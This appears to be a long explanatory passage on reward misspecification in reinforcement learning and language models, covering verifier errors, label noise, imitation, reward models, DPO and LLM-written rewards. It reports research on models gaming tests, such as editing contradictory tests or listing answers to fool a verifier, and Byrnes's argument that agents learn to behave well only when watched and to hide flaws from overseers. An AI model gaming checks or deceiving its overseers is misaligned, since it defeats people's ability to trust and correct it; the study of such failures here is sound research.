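More training can have the same effect as a larger network. In Riverraid, a different proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward did not fall as the networks grew, but it rose and then fell with longer training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger. If the true reward rises and then falls, the best place to stop is the turning point, but finding it requires measuring the true reward.

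Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the fall begins for language models trained with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each answer. They assume that it accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). This share falls when

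p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

Suppose the verifier accepts half of the model's answers, and 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the acceptance rate rises by one percentage point and that error rate stays the same, the share of answers that are both accepted and correct rises by 0.9 points. If the error rate among accepted answers also rises by about 1.8 points, the gain disappears. If it rises by more than that, the reward goes up while the model gets worse. Accepted wrong answers can also reinforce themselves, because the more often the model gives them, the more they contribute to each update.

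*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment where language models could cheat to earn reward. Cheating set in at about the time the true reward levelled off in two models and fell in two others.

Nobody can tell from a verifier's decisions alone whether the answers it accepts are right. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of training looks the same either way. When they checked some of the answers for correctness and used the results to correct the training, wrong answers became less common and correct ones more common.

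A designer can also compare a new policy with an older one that people trust. Pan and colleagues tested several programs that flagged a policy when its actions differed too much from the trusted policy's. Each program they reported in detail had an AUC below 0.6 (random guessing gives 0.5) on at least one of five tasks.

### Do more capable models exploit rewards more?

Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often did worse on the true reward. More recent evidence, mostly from language models that write code, is mixed.

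*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks with tests that contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. More capable models generally cheated more on tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 76% of the tasks where one expected result was wrong and on 54% of those with two contradictory tests. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found that cheating declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, while o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on ambiguous problems.

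*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. Agents had to build 30 programs, ranging from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. They could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. Almost all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones. Even the strongest models had some gap between the two scores. The gap was larger for bigger programs, with its 90th percentile growing by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code.

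Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. Some of the gap came from deliberate hacking, such as a "compiler" that just looked up the answers to the visible tests. But an agent that honestly tries to build a database and makes mistakes when combining features also has a gap. Weaker models make more of these mistakes, so the trend may partly reflect skill.

*ImpossibleBench* has no honest way to pass, so skill can only help a model cheat, whereas a more skilled model is more likely to find the honest way to pass *SpecBench*. The difficulty of finding an honest solution would explain why *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most models hacked more often as tasks became harder. *EvilGenie* similarly can't rule out that better models shift their hacking to harder tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, however, models cheated less on difficult programming problems than on easier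 ones, perhaps because cheating was also harder there.

Instructions also affect how often models cheat. On short programming problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and report faulty tests. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, a prompt about valid methods reduced reward hacking by only about 6 percentage points. Overall, the judges classed the agent's final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions.

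Most of these benchmarks test finished models, so they measure how often models exploit a flawed test but not the effect of further training on that test. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, trained agents on the faulty reward itself.

### Tasks that no reward can express

For some tasks, the designer can't write an exactly correct reward even in principle. One example was the robot that had to keep to the same side in two rooms. Abel and colleagues' simplest example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whether left, right, up or down. The state is the robot's cell, so the reward can't depend on how the robot got there.

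Suppose the robot may start in any cell and should keep moving in one direction, with all four directions equally good. A robot that starts in cell B may go right or up, so both moves from B must be worth the same. But then a robot that starts in cell A, moves right into B and turns up also gets the highest return, although it has changed direction. As with the two rooms, adding the previous move to the state fixes this.

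A designer can sometimes express an intention by relaxing how closely the reward must match it. Suppose the robot in the two rooms may do anything except keep right in both. If left-left, left-right and right-left all have the same return, right-right must have it too. But if the designer only needs the three good policies to score higher than right-right, a reward of 1 for each room where the robot keeps left is enough. The good policies then get returns of 2, 1 and 1, and right-right gets 0.

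Such cases also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets had no suitable reward, and suitable rewards were rarer when the acceptable policies differed more. Skalse and colleagues examined a smaller environment, with two states and two actions. Its four deterministic policies can be ranked in 24 ways, but only 12 of these rankings correspond to any reward.

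Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks, each of two environments has a reward that works, but no single reward works in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a correct reward, even if one exists for every environment.

### Small errors in labels and losses

Supervised learning tolerates small errors better than reinforcement learning does. If a faulty loss differs from the right one by at most ε on every example, the network with the lowest faulty loss is at most 2ε worse than the best network, measured by the right loss. This bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the errors don't add up over time.

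A few labels can even be completely wrong. If 2% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, the measured error rate of any network on that dataset is within 2 percentage points of its true error rate there. An agent, however, may be able to spend all its time in the few situations where its reward is faulty.

Supervised learning can tolerate many more wrong labels if the mistakes are random. Suppose annotators sort photographs into cats and dogs and get a random 20% wrong. A clear photograph of a cat still gets the label "cat" 80% of the time, so a network that picks the more likely label is right. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much useful information the labels retain for each input. With two classes, their measure is

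signal strength = (p̃ − ½) / (p − ½)

where p is the probability that the true label is "cat" and p̃ is the probability that the recorded label is "cat". If the result is negative, the signal strength is 0. With 20% random mistakes, it is 0.6 for every photograph. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any threshold κ above 0,

excess true error ≤ share of inputs with signal strength of κ or less + (1/κ) × excess error on the recorded labels

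Excess error is the amount by which an error rate exceeds the lowest achievable one. If the signal strength is 0.6 everywhere, a network with an excess error of 3 percentage points on the recorded labels has an excess error of at most 5 points on the true labels.

Systematic mistakes are worse. Suppose 2% of the photographs show a breed of cat that annotators usually label as a dog. These photographs have a signal strength of 0 and can add up to 2 percentage points to the error rate. In the worst case, they add at least 1 point for any method that uses only the recorded labels. But the added error can't exceed the share of affected photographs.

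Zhu and colleagues conclude that simply training as if every label were correct is close to the best possible approach without further assumptions. They tested this on CIFAR-N, a set of photographs with human labelling errors. A simple classifier, built on features that another network had learned without labels, achieved the best results reported at the time.

According to *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), numerous studies have found that wrong labels still reduce accuracy. One reason is that they weaken the signal, so the network needs more data. In the bound for networks trained on noisy labels, the part of the error due to limited data is proportional to 1/(κ√n), where κ is the signal strength and n is the number of examples. A signal strength of 0.6 therefore requires about 2.8 times as many examples as perfect labels for the same guarantee.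 If 40% of the labels are wrong at random, the signal strength is only 0.2, and the network needs 25 times as many. Wrong labels also distort the network's probabilities. With 20% random mistakes, cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives a clear photograph of a cat a 0.8 probability of being a cat, instead of 1.

These guarantees concern the share of wrong decisions, where one example can count for at most one mistake, but squared error has no such limit. If 99 of 100 temperature readings are 20 degrees and someone mistypes the last one as 2,000, the single prediction with the lowest squared error is 39.8 degrees, while the one with the lowest absolute error is still 20.

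## Learning the reward instead of writing it

Supervised learning works fairly well with imperfect labels, so designers often try to use it in place of a handwritten reward. For example, someone demonstrates the task or compares finished attempts, and a network learns from these data what the designer wants. Most of these methods still train an agent to maximise a learned reward, and the agent can then reach situations that the data don't cover.

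### Copying a demonstrator

The apartment robot could have learned from a driver's steering angles through imitation learning, without any reward. The dataset is fixed during training, but once the network drives, its own steering determines which images the camera records next.

Suppose the network makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations the driver recorded. A mistake may steer the robot towards a wall at an angle the driver never allowed, and in the worst case the network then gets every later step wrong. The chance of at least one mistake by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, so the expected number of wrong steps in a drive of T steps is the sum of these chances from t = 1 to T. For ε = 0.1%, the totals are as follows.

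| Number of steps or photographs | Expected errors on separate photographs | Expected wrong steps on a drive, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the total error of imitation can grow with the square of the length of the task. When a robot imitates a driver, for example, doubling the drive from 100 to 200 steps can almost quadruple the number of wrong steps. In many tasks errors grow more slowly, because a robot that drifts slightly off course often comes back to a situation it was trained on.

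A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The trained network drives, the human driver says how they would have steered in the situations it reached, and the designer adds these labels to the dataset and retrains the network. If the driver can recover quickly from any mistake, the total error grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. But the dataset now depends on the network, and the robot has to get into bad situations before anyone can label how to recover from them.

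Imitation also limits how good the agent can become. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that copying people can produce competence in many tasks but probably not superhuman ability. They write that an agent trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have approached a physical problem in Newtonian terms, and would have needed experiments to get further. They cite AlphaProof as a program that did go beyond its human data. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

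A designer who wants an agent to do more than copy demonstrations can use inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the demonstrations as evidence of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. It infers a reward function from the demonstrated behaviour and then trains an agent on it.

### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues apply the same idea to rewards that a designer has already written. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for the target, dirt and grass, and tests it on maps that contain nothing else. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover, so it may drive straight through if it takes the reward literally.

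Their method treats Alice's reward as an observation about what she wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × true return of the behaviour it produces in the training world)

The number k measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then assigns each candidate true reward a probability based on the reward Alice wrote.

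A candidate reward that values grass above dirt gets a low probability, because someone who wanted that would be unlikely to have written Alice's reward. But the training world has no lava, so the value a candidate assigns to lava has no effect on the return there. A true reward that severely punishes lava explains Alice's choice exactly as well as one that ignores it. The robot can therefore trust her reward on grass and dirt, but it has learned nothing about lava.

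The robot then has to plan a route despite this uncertainty. In one of their experiments, the target is worth 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. Suppose a short route crosses four cells of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses four cells of dirt and three of grass. Suppose also the robot considers three possible rewards for lava equally likely.

| Reward for lava | Return of the short route | Return of the detour |
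|---|---|---|
| −5 | −3.6 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| +5 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Average | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Worst case | −3.6 | 0.8 |

A robot that maximises the average return still drives through the lava, because averaging cancels out the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the highest worst-case return. This rule needs a baseline. If the baseline is one particular route, that route always scores zero, and the robot takes it unless another is better under every candidate reward. The researchers got the best results by using the average mix of terrain in the training world as the baseline.

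In tests on small simulated maps with 5% lava, a cautious robot using this method entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. In a harder version, the cautious robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each cell, but it still mostly avoided the lava. Both robots did worse when the reward was based on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to find a reward on the raw numbers that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's output, and estimate how uncertain that reward was. In another test, the robots had two sensors that agreed on every cell in training, but some cells on the test maps registered as the target on only one. The literal robot headed for those cells, while the cautious one went to a target on which both sensors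 agreed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids valuable things, such as a pot of gold. They expect asking the designer about uncertain cases to matter more than avoiding them. The method also had to solve a planning problem exactly, and it works only if the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward.

The method helps with situations the designer never considered, but not with a reward that already fails where the designer tested it. The hobbyist's collision penalty led to circling in the apartment it was written for. A robot that assumed the penalty worked well there would infer that the hobbyist probably wanted it to move in circles.

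### Learning a reward from comparisons

The hobbyist could have recognised the problem on sight. A reward model uses this ability: it is a network trained on human judgements to predict a reward. People usually compare two recorded behaviours, A and B, and say which is better. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that they choose A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

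where R(A) and R(B) are the returns that the reward model gives the two behaviours. Training minimises the cross-entropy, −ln P(the behaviour the person chose).

Suppose A is a drive around the apartment and B is a drive in circles, and the reward model currently gives them returns of 2 and 1. The formula gives a 0.73 probability that a person will choose A. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. After a choice of A, training raises the return of A and lowers that of B, without anyone having to explain what is wrong with circling.

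Specifying the reward is now a supervised learning problem with the same loss as the tumour classifier. If 80% of people prefer A to B, the expected loss is lowest when A's return is higher than B's by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The designer can test the reward model on new comparisons. Comparisons only give information about differences between returns, so adding 100 to every return would not change the loss.

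The formula also assumes that people disagree more often when two returns are close. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) call this assumption limiting in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, and some of their experiments assume instead that the person always picks the behaviour with the higher return. Neither assumption holds if people judge by something other than the return, as when they choose a position for its prospects and the model treats that position as rewarding in itself.

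Christiano and colleagues made the method widely known in 2017, when they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons of short video clips. OpenAI reported that in the same project, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The labels matched what people thought they saw, so a reward model with a lower loss would not have helped.

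### When the agent outruns the reward model

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of behaviours, but a policy trained to maximise its score soon behaves in ways those comparisons don't cover. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judges because the experiment needed an enormous number of judgments. The gold model labelled comparisons of a language model's answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised the language model's answers for a smaller model's score and tracked the gold model's score.

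In the simplest method, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The researchers measured the distance from the original language model as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, measured from a starting value of 0, closely followed the curve

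gold score = d × (a − b × d)

The numbers a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen here for illustration, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from, n | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The small reward model's own score rises with every row of the table, so it can't be used to detect when the gold score starts to fall. With reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n, the gold score followed a similar curve, d × (a − b × ln d). Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

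Many designers subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the original. In this experiment, the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early. But the gold model was also a network, so the curve shows how fast two networks' scores diverge. A network's scores may diverge from people's judgments at a different rate.

The 2025 result that the true reward has at most one turning point is consistent with this pattern. Designers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour and retrain the reward model, much as DAgger collects new labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that each round requires training a policy, running it and asking people again, which is expensive or dangerous when the policy controls a real machine.

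### One loss for both steps

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for language models. Its derivation starts from the usual objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. If x is a question and y an answer, the policy that maximises this objective is

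π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β × ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β × ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same question, so the term with Z(x) cancels. If a person prefers answer A to answer B, the loss is therefore

−ln σ(β × ln[π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β × ln[π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)])

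with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Every quantity in it comes from the two models and the recorded pair.

With β = 0.1, the loss starts at ln 2, or 0.693, when the policy equals the reference model. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls to 0.626.

This resembles supervised learning in that the dataset is fixed, the loss is cross-entropy and the model doesn't generate anything during training, so it can't find answers that a reward model overrates. But a label in ordinary supervised learning identifies the right output, while here the person has said only that A is better than B. The loss is also 0.626 if the probability of A falls to half its original value and that of B falls to an eighth. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which people may never have compared.

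The loss also has no minimum when every comparison favours A over B. It keeps falling as the probability of B approaches zero, however small the real difference in quality. The penalty for moving away from the reference model no longer prevents this, because the implied difference in reward grows without limit.

DPO also leads to over-optimisation in practice. Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that results from DPO and two related methods got worse as the policy moved further from the reference model, much as they do with separate reward models. Sometimes the decline began before the first pass through the dataset was complete. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4, to judge the answers, so their measure of quality was also a proxy for human judgment.

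### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the reward function as program code. *Eureka*, published by Ma and colleagues in 2023, had GPT-4 write several reward functions for a simulated robot. A program trained an agent with each one and reported the results to GPT-4, which then revised the best function. The final functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

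Eureka chose between rewards using each task's own measure of success, such as how far a robot ran, and its results were judged by the same measure. It usefully automated the search for hints that help an agent learn, but people had already specified the task by writing down what counted as success. Eureka also tuned the rewards by trial and error, so they could suit one learning algorithm better than another.

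Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked whether a language model can specify a reward before any agent has acted in the environment. They found that simply asking the model for one often works badly. Their method, EARS, splits the task into two parts.

In the first stage, one language model plays a person with a stake in the outcome and another plays a facilitator. They discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. For a pandemic lockdown policy, these might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and the available hospital capacity. The models write code for each feature and guess the range its total could fall in over an episode.

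The second stage sets the weights. The program invents outcomes by picking a random total for each feature from its range, then asks which of two outcomes is better. One might have few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown, and the other more cases under looser rules. The program looks for pairs that differ in at most two features and that the weightings still consistent with earlier answers rank most differently. Some outcomes could never happen, but the answers still show how to trade one feature against another.

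They tested EARS on three of the environments Pan and colleagues used, with two different true rewards for each. They measured the results with the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares how the learned and true rewards rank 500 recorded episodes. In the experiment below, a language model answered the comparisons using a written description of the goals. A "realistic" description resembles what a careful person might write, while a "detailed" one comes from the code of the true reward. The figures are for insulin treatment of a patient with diabetes.

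| True reward | Description | Language model writes the reward directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly health risk | Realistic | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Mainly health risk | Detailed | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Mainly cost of treatment | Realistic | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Mainly cost of treatment | Detailed | 0.84 | 0.95 |

With no description of the goals, the directly written reward scored 0.16 for health risk, so even the detailed description made little difference. Each average comes from only three runs, and the directly written rewards varied widely. EARS also did better than direct writing in most of the other cases, but it did worse in one version of the traffic task.

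In a separate experiment, the answers came from the true reward instead of a language model. EARS needed no more comparisons than methods that learned from real episodes, and often fewer. But the true reward can't score an invented outcome, so the researchers fitted a substitute to the same 500 episodes they later used for the test, which makes the result less reliable.

A high coefficient is also weak evidence that a learned reward can withstand over-optimisation. The 500 episodes came from agents training on the true reward, and the researchers did not train any agent on the learned rewards because they considered it too resource-intensive. An agent that exploits a mistake in a learned reward might behave in ways that none of those episodes contain. The study also had no human participants, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge invented outcomes sensibly.

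### Rewards that users correct

Silver and Sutton see a different weakness in human comparisons. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it can miss a good idea, and an agent trained on that judgement will never discover it. They prefer rewards based on consequences, such as whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty. They think future agents will learn mostly from such signals over months or years.

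A single signal can't express everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that is itself a neural network. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback changes how the network combines the signals. The agent optimises the measured signals, while a slower process adjusts the reward to please the user. If the agent started to make far too many paperclips, people's concerned feedback would change the reward before the agent did serious damage. Silver and Sutton compare this to people revising a target when they see others gaming it, and they concede that it can't guarantee perfect alignment.

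Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that such agents are coming but thinks the plan would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he looks for loopholes in the suggested rewards. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or improve the exam results by bribing the examiner. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user into reporting it. He argues that adjusting the mixture of signals doesn't help if every possible mixture rewards something dangerous.

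Byrnes accepts that today's designers can usually fix a bad reward by watching the agent, switching it off and changing the code. He worries that this will stop working once an agent can plan around it. An agent whose goals differ from the designer's would treat a programmer who might intervene as an obstacle, and hiding the problem may be its best way to avoid correction. Limiting the agent to goals for the next hour would reduce the danger but give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Silver said in a podcast that he did not claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

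In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, also from 2025, Byrnes extends the argument to any reward that depends only on outward behaviour, which includes nearly all the rewards in use. A penalty for lying reaches the agent only when someone detects the lie, so it is in effect a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a successful lie earns 5, a detected one costs 20 and honesty earns 0. If q is the chance of detection, lying has an expected reward of

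5 × (1 − q) − 20 × q

which is positive whenever q is below 20%. Raising the penalty to 95 lowers the threshold to 5%, but an agent that lies more skilfully can get below that too. In the gridworld with a supervisor, both algorithms learned to take the forbidden shortcut only when nobody was watching. Byrnes expects a powerful agent to carry this lesson much further and to act cooperatively while it waits for a chance to do as it likes.

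The gridworld shows that an agent can learn to behave differently when unobserved, but not that it would go on to deceive people in general. Byrnes predicts that from how he thinks learning works, and nobody has yet built the kind of agent he has in mind.

He thinks rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts as well as its actions might avoid this problem. He believes human compassion and the wish to follow norms come from innate rewards of this kind, and he has called for a research field of reward function design to find out whether similar rewards could work in machines. He doesn't claim to have a design. A program that reads an agent's thoughts would also make mistakes, and training could favour thoughts that the program misreads.

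One commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that companies may have to solve the problem before their agents become dangerous. The commenter argued that an agent whose research papers only look convincing is not much use, so faulty rewards would limit what agents can do as well as make them less safe. Byrnes answered that a simple reward could avoid this, with the owner pressing a reward button only after confirming that the work succeeded, for instance once the money is in the bank. He thought this would produce profitable agents until one became capable enough to seize the button.

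Another commenter doubted that reinforcement learning alone could make an agent care about the world instead of its own reward signal. People refuse drugs that would make them feel successful, the commenter argued, because evolution gave them other concerns. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning can explain the refusal. A person judges a plan by what they have learned to value, and someone who has never taken a drug has not learned to want it. This also means an agent's goals can differ from the reward its designer wrote, as they did for the agent that ran past the coin.

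The first commenter and Byrnes disagree about how well people can check an agent's work. The commenter thinks that in many fields, including AI safety research, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so people could reward agents for doing safety research properly. Byrnes agrees for many products, since anyone can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry. He disagrees for safety research, because experts have argued for years without settling which ideas are right, and an agent rewarded for convincing them could succeed with a wrong idea.

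## Language models trained first by a loss and then by a reward

Language models allow a more direct comparison of losses and rewards, because developers usually train the same network on both. The network first learns to predict text, which is supervised learning. It then writes its own answers and receives a reward for them. The reward may come from a reward model, but for mathematics and programming many developers use a program that checks the answer.

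### Next-token prediction

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, the network predicts each token from the ones before it, and the label is the token that actually comes next. Nobody has to write labels, because every position in a text supplies its own. For a text of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

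This is the cross-entropy again, summed over all positions. Suppose the text is "The robot hit the wall". If the network gives "wall" a probability of 0.5 after reading the first four words, that position adds 0.69 to the loss, and if it gives "wall" only 0.05, the position adds 3.00.

The loss measures how well the network predicts what people wrote, whether or not it is true. If 70% of the texts that answer a question repeat a popular mistake, the loss is lowest when the network gives that mistake a probability of 0.7. Better training therefore brings the network closer to repeating the mistake 70% of the time.

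### One summariser trained in three ways

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained three versions of the same summarisation network, including the one that earned a high ROUGE score with broken sentences. They used 287,113 news articles with summaries written by people. The summaries average 53 tokens and each token is a label, so together they supply about 15 million labels.

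One version minimised the next-token loss on the human summaries. Paulus and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this loss. During training, the network mostly continues from the human's words, but afterwards it continues from its own, so its errors can build up as they do for a robot that copies a driver. The loss also treats only one summary of an article as correct, although there are many good ones.

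Another version started from the weights of the first and trained on a reward, ROUGE-L. This score depends on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both summaries, not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has m words and the two summaries have a and b words, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2m / (a + b)

Training used a policy-gradient method. The baseline for each randomly sampled summary was the score of a summary written by choosing the most probable word at each step. All the words in a sampled summary shared one score, so nothing identified which words were good.

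The last version was trained on a weighted sum of the loss and the reward. Five people then rated each version's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which version had written them. ROUGE-1 in the table counts shared single words, and both ROUGE scores are out of 100.

| Training signal | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
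| Reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Loss and reward | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained on the reward alone had the highest ROUGE-L score and by far the least readable summaries. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button ended with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." but scored 50 on ROUGE-1, against about 42 for the summary from the version trained on the loss.

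The formula may explain why such fragments raised the score. Suppose both summaries have 50 words and share a sequence of 20, for a score of 40/100 = 0.40. Adding one word to the model's summary raises the score to 42/101 = 0.416 if the word extends the shared sequence and lowers it to 40/101 = 0.396 if it doesn't. The extra word therefore raises the expected score if it has more than a 20% chance of a match, whether or not it belongs to a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues also tried rewarding shared word pairs, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

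The next-token loss would have penalised these fragments, because people rarely write them, but training on it did not make the summaries true. The version trained on the loss alone wrote that Button had been in Azerbaijan "for the first time since 2013". The human summary mentions Azerbaijan only because Formula 1 was due to race there for the first time the following season. The version trained on both signals also made an error, describing Button as a team mate in "the 11 races in Bahrain".

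The comparison is unusually clean because the loss and the reward both came from the same human summaries. The loss used every word of a summary as a label, while the reward used the summary only to compute a single overlap score. That score, ROUGE, was a crude measure even before anyone trained on it. Copying the first three sentences of each article scored 39.2 on ROUGE-1, higher than the network trained on the loss alone. But adding the reward to the loss slightly improved both human ratings, so a faulty reward can help when another signal limits how the network can earn it.

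### Rewards from automatic checkers

ROUGE can give a correct summary a low score because the summary uses different words from the reference. Mathematics and programming allow a stricter test. A program can compare the model's final answer with a stored one, or run the model's code on test cases, and give a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Researchers call training with this reward reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Since the reward is either 1 or 0, training maximises the share of answers that the program accepts.

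A checker avoids some of a human rater's mistakes. Confident wording doesn't affect its result, and a check of an object's height would catch a simulated hand that only appeared to hold the object. But a checker can still accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* how to correct for these errors if they are random and the designer knows how common they are.

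Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. The designer can make the average rewards match those from a perfect checker by replacing the reward of 1 with (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 and the reward of 0 with (0 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.14, where 0.7 is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2. A correct answer then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

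Real test suites make a different kind of mistake, because a wrong program that passes once passes every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect on a small language model that learned to solve 250 short programming tasks. In one condition, a program earned the reward by passing its task's original tests, usually about three. In the other, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests.

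The original tests inflated the reward by about 8 percentage points. They accepted 2,821 programs that the larger set rejected, and an audit found that 48% of these were wrong. Yet on new tasks, the models trained with the larger set scored only 0.2 percentage points higher. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, and the share of such programs did not grow during training. Zhang therefore thinks that training preserved errors the model already made instead of teaching it to exploit the tests. The design was registered in advance and two other model families gave similar main results, but all the models were small.

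### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts of how faulty checkers affect training. In the first, training is robust to the checker's mistakes, and any cheating comes from the original model. In the second, training amplifies the cheating. Zhang's results fit the first account, but other experiments support the second.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some labelled as eastbound, and asked for a rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the labels. A model can therefore pass by listing the answers, for example "train 0 is eastbound". To detect this, the researchers ran a second check in which the trains had new names but the same cars, so that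 a real rule would still pass but a list of names would fail.

Two copies of a model with 7 billion weights were trained, one with each checker. With the original checker, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score from the original checker kept rising while the other levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the checker that used renamed trains, the gap stayed close to zero. The runs differed only in the checker, so this is strong evidence that the weakness in the reward caused the cheating.

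The comparison of finished models is less clear. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 listed answers 4 times and the much smaller GPT-5 nano 368 times. None of the eight models that apparently had no training with checkers listed answers, but OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, so Helff and colleagues had to presume how it did. Training with checkers also doesn't always lead to cheating. Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights, never listed answers, while a version with longer reinforcement learning did so 13 times.

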